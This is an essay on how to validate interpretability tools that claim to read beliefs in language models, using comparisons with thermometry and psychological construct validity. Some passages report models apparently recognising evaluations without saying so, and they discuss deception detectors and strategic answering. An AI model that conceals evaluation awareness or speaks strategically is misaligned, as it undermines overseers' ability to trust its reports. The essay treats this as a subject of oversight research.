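# Validating interpretability tools for belief and reference without an agreed theory of either

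## What interpretability tools read, and what checking them requires

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that examines the inside of a neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. Most current work concerns large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, not the mechanisms it produces, so there is no specification to consult when a model does something odd. Some researchers describe their findings in mental terms, saying that a model "believes" a statement or has an internal state that is "about" a certain person. Checking such a finding means comparing it with the right answer, but there is no agreed theory of what makes an answer about a model's beliefs right.

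Every tool works from a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, with no labels to show what they represent. Qwen 3.5-2B, one of two small models used in *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), has 24 layers and computes 2,048 numbers per token at each, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces nearly a million. Researchers usually treat each list as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers, and researchers can measure how far along it a given activation lies.

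### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, giving a label or a score. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes the score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a learned list of weights and b is a constant. Training it means finding a direction w along which examples with the property lie further out than examples without it. This requires labelled examples, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a probe can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined precisely enough to build good data.

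Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Each is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recurring directions, called features, from a dictionary that may hold millions. This produces a list of the active features and their strengths. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for, often by reading the texts on which it is most active. The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which replacing the real activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform plain linear methods at predicting labelled properties.

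Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. One type, the activation oracle, takes activations and a question and returns an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study on about a million examples with known answers. Each example is a prompt with activations added at placeholder positions, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive.

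A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models trained together at the AI company Anthropic. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other rebuilds the activation from the passage alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not directly depend on whether the passage is true, and the passages contain plain errors about the input, including quotations of text that wasn't in it.

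A causal intervention is an experiment in which the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and observes how the output changes. Suppose the two prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one turns "Paris" into "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues, who give this example, add that the swap cannot locate what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

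Developers want these tools because a model's words may leave out something that matters for safety. Before releasing a model, they place it in staged scenarios where it could do harm, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders for this reason in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, the generated explanations showed signs that the model thought it was being evaluated, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

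A result like this treats an activation as being about something. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers. For example, a direction along which French sentences lie further out than others is a candidate vehicle, and its content, if it has any, might be that the text is in French. But the same direction might instead represent accented letters, or European politics if the French sentences all came from a parliament. Theories of content disagree about what would determine which of these it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes well-known work that uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content, sometimes within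 one paper.

### A probe for French

Validation is routine for a property such as whether a sentence is in French. Suppose a team labels 5,000 sentences in several languages as French or not French. They run the sentences through the model, average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and train a linear probe on 4,000 of the averages. They test the probe on the other 1,000, of which 200 are French. If the probe flags 210 sentences, 190 of them correctly, its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are French, is 190/210, or about 0.90. Its recall, the share of French sentences that it flags, is 190/200, or 0.95. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this form for more than 100 properties and combines the two measures into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.93 in this example.

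Those figures depend on where the team sets the threshold for flagging a sentence. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

These numbers all depend on the marks beside the 1,000 sentences. The marks are the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test case, known independently of the tool under test. Anyone who reads French can supply them without access to the model, and two annotators who disagree can reread the sentence.

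A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, the score of a simpler method on the same test. In the example, a rule that always answers "not French" is right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 82% would be only a slight improvement. Probes need a further check because they can memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard one, a control task in which researchers assign labels to words at random and train a probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, the original score reflected its ability to memorise the label for each word.

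The choice of negative examples matters as much. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may detect people in general, and if they are all names of other people, it may respond to anything political. The French probe has the same weakness if all its negative examples are in Chinese, because it could then succeed by telling the scripts apart. Even a perfect AUROC does not establish what a detector responds to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists single neurons that score 1.000 on a language task. One neuron's description concerns French connectors and conjunctions, and another's concerns tokens corresponding to "Answer". With French, though, researchers can always add sentences that would expose the confusion, label them and test again.

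### The same procedure for belief

If the team tests for "is believed by the model" instead of "is in French", they can still collect statements such as "Lyon is in France", run them through the model, record the activations, train a probe and hold back a fifth of the data. But the labelling fails. Annotators can't tell by reading "Lyon is in France" whether the model believes it, because that isn't a fact about the sentence.

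Labelling statements as true or false can make a truth detector outscore a belief detector in a test meant to measure belief detection. Suppose the model has beliefs and is mistaken about 50 of the 1,000 test statements. A perfect belief detector would disagree with the labels on those 50 and score 95%, while a perfect truth detector would score 100%. Labels based on the model's answers would count a correct reading as an error whenever those answers differ from the model's beliefs, and those are the cases developers want the tool for. Labels read off the activations would come from the tool itself or from another tool that also needs validation.

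*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes giving an activation oracle one activation from a model and asking, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The experimenters ask with the options in both orders, to cancel out a known bias toward the option named last, and compare how strongly the oracle favours each option. But the oracle was trained with the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, which uses questions whose answers are known from the text, such as what tone an instruction asked for, what sentiment a review expresses or whether a statement is true. Its answer about the model's belief therefore depends on that training carrying over to a different kind of question.

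Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give "What language is this text in?" and "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" as examples of questions for such an oracle. They state that they cannot check readings of evaluation awareness against ground truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. Instead, they used three manipulations that should raise or lower the model's confidence that it is being tested. They compared evaluations with real use, pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more natural. The readings generally moved in the expected direction, though several differences after rewriting were within noise. They claim agreement in direction only, and warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

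This is evidence that the readings follow something connected with testing, but it is weaker evidence that they follow a belief. A detector of test-like wording would also separate evaluations from ordinary use, and its readings would also fall when the wording became more natural. The pushing experiment does not rule out this explanation either, because the researchers derived their direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and such a prompt introduces the topic of testing along with any belief about it.

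### Presence, use and the right name

Much of the trouble comes from using one score to judge three things: whether the activations contain the information, whether the network uses it, and whether researchers are right to call the state a belief or to say that it is about a particular thing.

Probes test whether information is present in the activations. A score well above the baselines on held-out sentences shows that the activations differ systematically between French and other text. A low score is harder to interpret, as is a verbaliser's failure to mention something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a concept in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies blind spots where that ability is missing.

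A probe can detect information that a network makes little use of. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order, a task where every relevant quantity can be computed exactly. On the harder versions, a probe could estimate how many brackets were open, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true counts. Deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking the single link that carries information from an opening bracket to its matching closing bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. The networks had only two layers. Further experiments also suggested that the bracket-depth directions help to set up that link, so it would be too strong to call them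 unused.

Deleting directions can also leave the information they carry recoverable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions it had identified with language from a model's activations, then trained a new probe on what remained. The probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. A network might recover the information in the same way, which is why *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information it carries. Changing the output is more informative. When Srivastav pushed Qwen's activations along a language direction at layer 18 while the model was answering English prompts, 99.4% of the characters it produced were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of equal size.

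That result doesn't settle what to call the direction, which might control script rather than language. Srivastav therefore repeated the experiment with English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and could again switch the output completely. This check was possible because everyone agrees on how language and script differ, and can produce text where one changes without the other. The corresponding check for belief needs cases where a model believes something untrue, or represents a statement without believing it. Williams and colleagues add that content alone does not make a belief, because a system could represent the house being on fire as something it takes to be true or as something it intends to bring about. Telling these cases apart requires some view of what belief is.

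The 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified is an example of how easily the questions are confused. An automatic grader read each explanation and decided whether it expressed awareness of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the grader by hand on 186 explanations and found 97% agreement. This is a sound validation of the same kind as the French one, because people can read a passage and see whether it refers to a test. But they count the excerpt "Consistent with swebench task format" as expressing awareness. A model that met many such problems in training could represent their format without representing anything about its current situation, and the 26% would include such cases along with those where the model does represent that it is being evaluated.

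## The argument that validation needs a theory, and the replies to it

Nobody can tell by reading a statement whether a model believes it. That difficulty is the starting point for a general argument against tools that claim to detect belief or reference:

1. To validate a tool, researchers compare its readings with cases where they know the right answer.
2. To know the right answer about belief or reference, they need a criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether a state is a belief or what it is about.
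3. To justify a criterion, they need a theory of belief or reference.
4. Researchers and philosophers have not agreed on such a theory.
5. So researchers cannot validate these tools.

People who work on interpretability usually make parts of this argument, seldom the whole. On a research forum, one participant imagines applying two methods to the same image classifier. According to one method, the classifier recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, and according to the other, by their eyes and tails. Without a ground truth, nobody can tell which is right. Someone suggests in reply that the ground truth would have to be an exact definition of whatever the researcher claims to have found. Researchers have such a definition for modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so they can check their methods on networks that perform it. Others complain that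 no benchmark measures how well researchers understand a network's internals, whereas public benchmarks soon expose bad ideas for making models more capable.

Filan puts a similar problem to the interpretability researcher Peter Hase in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. A method that starts from human concepts may impose them on a network that doesn't use them, while a method that assumes very little leaves researchers with nothing obvious to check its results against. Hase suggests comparing methods by how much they help with practical tasks, such as correcting a model's mistakes. He also mentions trying them on networks designed to work in a known way.

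Williams and colleagues support the step from criterion to theory. Lying is usually defined as saying something one does not believe, so a lie detector that reads activations depends on some account of belief. They add that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs. But they don't conclude that validation is impossible. They want philosophers to help interpretability researchers sharpen their definitions and experiments, though they deny that philosophy has ready-made answers.

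As it stands, the argument is that validation needs a justified theory and that no agreed theory exists, but a theory can be justified without being agreed. A developer might have good reasons for a theory that others reject, and could use it to validate a tool to its own satisfaction. So the argument could establish at most that researchers cannot validate these tools in a way that everyone ought to accept. That would still matter, because an outside auditor with a different theory could reject the tool based on the same test results.

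The argument also doesn't apply to many claims about networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Researchers need no view about belief to test whether a certain activation makes the model answer "Rome". The argument applies once someone calls that activation a belief about Italy.

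### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The history of the thermometer is a counterexample to the claim that a justified criterion needs a theory. Physicists had trustworthy thermometers before they could explain temperature by the motion of molecules, and while they still disagreed about what heat was. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells this history in a book, which NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* follow chapter by chapter.

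A thermometer with a numbered scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each maker marked thermometers to a private standard. Fixed points proposed in that period include melting butter, the greatest heat of summer, blood heat and the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars. Choosing among them looks circular, because checking that butter always melts at the same temperature seems to require a working thermometer.

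People got out of the circle in stages. They could tell hot from cold by touch well enough to see that liquid in a tube rises as it gets hotter. They could then use such a tube, called a thermoscope when it has no numbers on it, to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. Thermoscopes also helped people find events that happen at a steady enough temperature to serve as fixed points. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each new standard has to agree well enough with the one before it, but may correct it in particular cases.

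Scientists standardized the boiling point of water for thermometers before anyone had a settled explanation of boiling. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on fixed points, which dealt with the effect of air pressure by adopting a standard pressure, but other causes of variation remained. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the dissolved air from water, which then boiled at 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac recorded boiling at 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one. The temperature of the steam above the water varied less, so it became the standard. This was partly luck. Around 1880 John Aitken found that without dust, steam can cool below its usual point without condensing, and ordinary air happens to contain enough dust to prevent this. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the achievement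 as making phenomena stable enough to use as standards.

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. NYU's notes compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Each thermometer relies on a law X = f(Y), where X is the temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. Testing that law requires values of both X and Y, but nobody can yet measure X.

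De Luc tried to find the true temperatures by mixing boiling and freezing water in known proportions. For a mixture that should have been at 40.0 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he judged mercury the most accurate. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The test could not convince John Dalton, whose theory of heat implied that the amount varies.

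In 1847 Henri Victor Regnault avoided this dispute by testing thermometers for comparability. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is any good, instruments of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed the test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury read 360.5°C in one kind of glass and 354°C in another. Two air thermometers filled to different pressures passed, differing by at most 0.29°C up to about 340°C. Regnault needed no theory of heat for this test, only the assumption that a real quantity has one value in a given situation.

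Comparability can rule out an instrument, but it can't show that a scale is correct. Several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another, and a thermometer filled with a different gas did diverge from the air thermometer by up to 2.95 degrees. Standards can also agree without being well established. Critics of the clay thermometer that Josiah Wedgwood devised for very high temperatures relied on rival standards. According to NYU's account of Chang's view, these were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

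### Where belief differs from temperature

The history of the thermometer shows that people can have good reason to trust a measurement before they can explain what it measures. Whether the same is possible for measurements of belief depends on whether they have counterparts to touch, boiling water and Regnault's assumption.

Instead of touch, researchers can start from the everyday practice of working out what people think from what they say and do. Some philosophers treat this practice as more than a starting point. On Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a system has beliefs if describing it that way explains its behaviour well. But models' words are a poor guide here. Hase told Filan that language models give plausible explanations of their answers that don't match how they reached them. Training can also make a model's words misleading, a problem that didn't arise when people judged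 temperature by touch.

Statements that a model accepts in every neutral phrasing, such as "Paris is the capital of France", do provide something like a fixed point. But they are also true and common in the text that models learn from, so a detector of truth, a detector of familiar sentences and a detector of belief would all give the right reading on them. The detectors would disagree on a familiar falsehood that the model rejects, just as mercury, alcohol and water thermometers disagree between 0 and 100°C.

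Regnault's assumption that well-stirred water has one temperature at a time is the hardest to carry over to belief, because a model may accept a statement under one wording and reject it under another, or while playing a character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes two case studies, one of a belief that stays stable across contexts and one of a belief that is surprisingly sensitive to context. Until researchers know how common each kind is, they can't tell whether a reading changes with the wording because the tool is unreliable or because the belief itself changes. Two probes that disagree might even be tracking different states, each of which could reasonably be called a belief.

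Philosophers of measurement disagree about how much a history like that of temperature can justify. Many conclude that measurements can only fit together with one another and never give us facts independent of our interests. But Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement does give limited but true knowledge of stable features of the world. On this view, the success of thermometry depended on such features existing. Whether language models contain anything as stable that deserves the name "belief" is an empirical question that agreement about definitions would not settle.

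Researchers can demand comparability now, without an agreed theory of belief or reference, and some tools have trouble with it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none meets all three standards. Probing passes on reproducibility, while sparse autoencoders fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that the results of activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can vary with how researchers alter the input and which score they use. Mercury thermometers have a similar problem when their readings vary with the kind of glass, and users of a method like this need to fix the inconsistency before they argue about belief.

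### Construct validity

Psychology offers a closer precedent, because psychologists routinely measure attributes that have no agreed definition. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that testers can sometimes validate a test without comparing it with known cases. The comparison works when testers accept some outcome as the standard, as an employer does who only wants to predict job performance. Anxiety has no such outcome. A psychiatrist's rating is also a fallible measurement, and any better measure used to check it would need validating too. For these cases, they describe how to assess construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after.

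Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A test of academic ambition might produce the same result. Suppose further studies find correlations of 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt thinking and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with class and career aims, so it now looks unlikely that the test measures ambition.

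This reasoning relies on a set of expectations about how anxiety relates to other attributes and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set a nomological network. The network gives the word "anxiety" its scientific meaning, and it can be sparse and vague at first. They write that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is when they know all the laws involving it, and that meanwhile they can test predictions from the part of the network they have. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgements, but psychologists later came to trust a high score over the complaints of three teachers. So Cronbach and Meehl accept that validation needs some theory, but they think an incomplete one is enough and that the test and the theory can improve together.

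A small network for belief is easy to sketch. A model that believes a statement should usually accept its obvious consequences, and good evidence against the statement should weaken the belief. Quoting the statement should not be enough to create the belief. These expectations lead to predictions about a probe. Its reading for "the bridge is closed" should rise a good deal after the model reads a notice from the city council, less after an anonymous rumour, and hardly at all after a character in a novel says so.

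However, Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test can't be publicly validated unless its users accept substantially the same network. They imagine one psychologist who counts only open attacks as aggression and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it doesn't. The lack of an agreed theory of belief is therefore a real obstacle, but a smaller one than it first appears, because people can agree that evidence should change a belief while disagreeing completely about what beliefs are.

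A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the test, the theoretical network or the experiment may be at fault. If a probe's reading doesn't fall when the model sees contrary evidence, its developer could decide that the probe has failed, or that models' beliefs resist evidence more than people's do. Cronbach and Meehl allow the second response only if the developer tests the revised network on fresh data. Otherwise the developer could rescue any probe by redefining belief to suit it.

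### Two properties and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offer a procedure that requires even less theory. They point out that every score reflects both a property and the method used to measure it, and that either can produce a correlation. In one study they re-examine, the experimenter measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. Hunger on the wheel correlated at 0.87 with thirst on the wheel but only at 0.48 with hunger on the obstruction box, so the wheel scores evidently depended a lot on the method.

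A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same property. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. Testing for both takes at least two properties and two methods, and Campbell and Fiske arrange the correlations in a table they call a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a probe detects which statements a model takes as true. One likely confusion is with statements that people commonly assert, such as "lightning never strikes the same place twice". The team collects 500 statements, including plenty of familiar falsehoods and obscure truths, and trains one probe for each property. It also questions the model, asking in several neutral phrasings whether each statement is true and, separately, whether people often say it. The share of "yes" answers is the score.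 All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Probe: taken as true | Probe: commonly asserted | Questioning: taken as true | Questioning: commonly asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe: taken as true** | (0.92) | | | |
| **Probe: commonly asserted** | 0.81 | (0.90) | | |
| **Questioning: taken as true** | 0.42 | 0.38 | (0.88) | |
| **Questioning: commonly asserted** | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.86) |

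The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation between a measure and a repeat of it, for example after retraining the probe on new examples or rewording the questions. The probe for what the model takes as true has a high reliability, at 0.92. Its correlation with questioning about the same property is 0.42, which is far above chance with 500 statements. A team that had calculated nothing else might report this as a successful validation.

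The other figures for this probe undermine that claim. Its correlation with the probe for common assertion is 0.81, though some of this could come from the shared method, since both probes read the same activations. But it also has a correlation of 0.63 with questioning about common assertion, which differs in both property and method. Campbell and Fiske require the 0.42 to be higher than either of these. The two properties should correlate to some extent, because people assert more truths than falsehoods, but their correlation is only 0.35 when both are measured by questioning. These figures suggest that the probe detects how familiar a statement is.

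The probe for common assertion does better. Its correlation of 0.70 with questioning about the same property is higher than the 0.63 and the 0.38, but lower than the 0.81 between the two probes. Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests usually failed this last comparison. They also require the properties to show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods researchers use, but checking this takes at least three properties.

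Someone could still defend the failed probe by arguing that the model does take familiar statements as true, and that later training has taught it to answer more accurately when questioned. The probe would then be right and the questioning misleading, but every number in the table would be the same. To decide between these explanations, the team would need a third method, such as a task in which the model has to rely on the statement without being asked about it.

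The methods also have to be independent of each other. If the team had trained the probe on the model's own answers, the 0.42 might have been 0.90, but the agreement would have come from the training and been little evidence about belief. And the matrix compares the target only with properties that someone thought to include. Campbell and Fiske meant their requirements to suit fields with little theory, and the team in this example never has to define belief. It does have to list other properties that are distinct from belief, and a longer list makes the test stronger.

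Real probes have failed in a similar way. *Position* (2026) describes stress tests of existing deception probes, using honest texts with surface features that often go with deception. Many of the probes had high false-alarm rates, including on harmless sarcasm and recited text. A sarcastic remark is literally false but not meant to deceive, so these probes may respond to falsehood or a certain style of writing instead of intent, as their developers wanted.

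Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to AI benchmarks, where the meaning of terms like "intelligence" is in doubt. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews how 445 articles handle construct validity and provides a checklist for designing new benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to 56 benchmarks. It tests whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly, and whether those rankings match more closely than rankings from benchmarks for different concepts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues, as Cronbach and Meehl did, that a network of expected relations is indispensable.

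Work on the "personality" of language models comes nearer to the problem of belief. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' scores on a new questionnaire with their scores on an established one. Since both are questionnaires, agreement between them might reflect how models fill in questionnaires. The comparison with behaviour is a more independent test, and it showed a gap. The experimenters relied mainly on human ratings of 300 responses, because a language model acting as judge might share the biases of the models it was judging. With only 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. The team with the belief probe could use thousands of statements, but its result would apply only to the one model it had studied.

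### Clear cases and disputed ones

Another reply is that validation needs known cases, but finding them doesn't require an agreed theory. People with different theories of belief still agree about many examples. In their interview, Filan and Hase contrast the view that beliefs are states that aim at truth with the view that they are stores of information that help a system reach its goals. Snow with a wolf's tracks in it carries information about the wolf, but under both views the snow doesn't believe that a wolf passed by. Such agreement may extend to models. Williams and colleagues report a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that a state can meet the requirements for belief to varying degrees. A state that met all of them to a high degree would count as a belief on most accounts.

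*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests looking for such cases in neutral contexts, where nothing encourages the model to deceive. There, it is fairly straightforward to define a belief as a disposition to answer consistently. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies this definition to multiple-choice exam questions. The experimenters ask each question ten times in a neutral setting and keep it only if the model chooses the same letter every time. The filter is fairly strict, but a model that chooses the same letter on 90% of tries would still pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

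Clear cases are good at exposing bad tools. If a probe labels an answer "not believed" when the model gives it consistently, acts on it and has no reason to fake it, the probe is wrong on almost any theory of belief. The sarcasm tests can expose bad tools in the same way, because no plausible definition of deception covers a sarcastic remark that everyone understands.

The reply is that developers care most about unclear cases. Filan describes a model that always answers that Paris is the capital of France, but only because it expects trouble if it says anything else. If a belief is whatever straightforwardly controls a model's answers, this model believes Paris is the capital. If beliefs lie behind the answers and a model can speak strategically, it may believe something different. A tool for catching strategic speech has to work on models like this one, but the two accounts of belief give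 it opposite labels.

*Telling FIBS* has the same problem. The experimenters first get the model's answer without a hint, then add a hint that pushes it towards a different letter, and label the changed answer deceptive. The label is correct if the model still believes its original answer. But a hint can also change what someone believes. A student who switches from B to C because a teacher seems to favour C may sincerely think that C is right. In another test, on politically censored topics, a second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the experimenters use only those scored above 90 or below 10. This makes the labels more dependable but limits the results to the responses that were easiest to label.

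A detector that succeeds on clear cases may still fail on disputed ones. Two detectors could both be right about 950 clear statements and disagree about all 50 disputed ones. A test on the clear statements would give both a perfect score and so no reason to prefer either. But the developer wanted the tool for the disputed statements, and the result for each of those depends on which detector is chosen.

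Researchers can narrow this gap by starting with cases that everyone accepts and working towards the less clear ones, as the makers of thermometers did. A hint that comes with a correct proof ought to change what a model believes, and a bare instruction to answer C ought not to. Hints from an expert, a stranger and a source that has been wrong before fall between these two. If a detector's readings changed in the expected order across these cases, researchers would have some reason to trust it on the intermediate ones. They would still have no independent way to check where the model stops being persuaded and starts merely complying.

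## Networks whose workings are known in advance

One way to check an interpretability tool independently is to test it on a network into which researchers have written an algorithm themselves. They know which variables the network computes and where it stores them, so they can see whether the tool finds this planted ground truth. The test needs no theory of belief or reference, because the variables are things like a running count or the position of a word.

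### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. Some instructions compute a value at each token separately, and others move information between tokens by selecting positions and averaging the values there.

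The main example is a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Given the input x, a, c, x, the program first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network compiled from this program computes 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

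Even this tiny network can show the difference between information that is present and information that the network uses. A probe for the letter x would succeed before the network had computed the mark, because the input encoding already separates x from other letters. Researchers can look up whether the later steps depend on the encoding or the mark, whereas in a trained language model they would have to work it out.

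But compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that each variable has its own directions, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into overlapping directions. A tool could do well on compiled networks because of this simpler structure.

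Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a step that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that two activations point the same way. The mismatch came from the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network had a separate direction for every possible place, while the compressed one seemed to use a single scale. The compiler's notes were therefore no longer exact ground truth, even though training had changed only the compression step. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation.

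### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train the whole network instead, but force it to follow a known circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together perform a task. They begin with a reference algorithm, usually a compiled program, and assign each of its variables to a component of the new network. Then they train the network with swaps:

1. Take two inputs, a base and a source.
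2. Run the reference algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it would have on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the matching component the activations it would have on the source.
4. Penalise the network if the two outputs differ.

This procedure, which earlier researchers devised, never tests the components that have no assigned variable. Suppose the task is to compute 3x + 2, and two of these spare components contribute x and −x. The contributions cancel, so the network gives the right answer and passes every swap. But changing either spare component would change the output, so the output depends on more than the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of spare components and penalise any change from the correct output. They train each network until it passes both kinds of swap on every validation example.

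The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. In that task, a network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, here "Mary".

A circuit-finding method scores each connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. The networks' designers know which connections do, so they can compute an AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate those connections from the rest. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal noticeably changes the output, beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components the network can do without (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen AUROC for ACDC was higher than a randomly chosen one for subnetwork probing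 about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Testing on known circuits therefore revealed a difference that the earlier comparison had not, at least for small networks with simple tasks.

The planted circuits may not be entirely correct. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of spare components with their average values, the output stayed the same, as it should. When they set those activations to zero, some spare components did affect the output. However, many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test, because a network may never produce such values in normal use.

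Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that can't find the circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. Their results give a reason to doubt this. Subnetwork probing and attribution patching both performed poorly, and both rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the training to 100% on both kinds of swap. If so, the methods may have done badly because of how the researchers made the networks, and might do better on a network with ordinary training.

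### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

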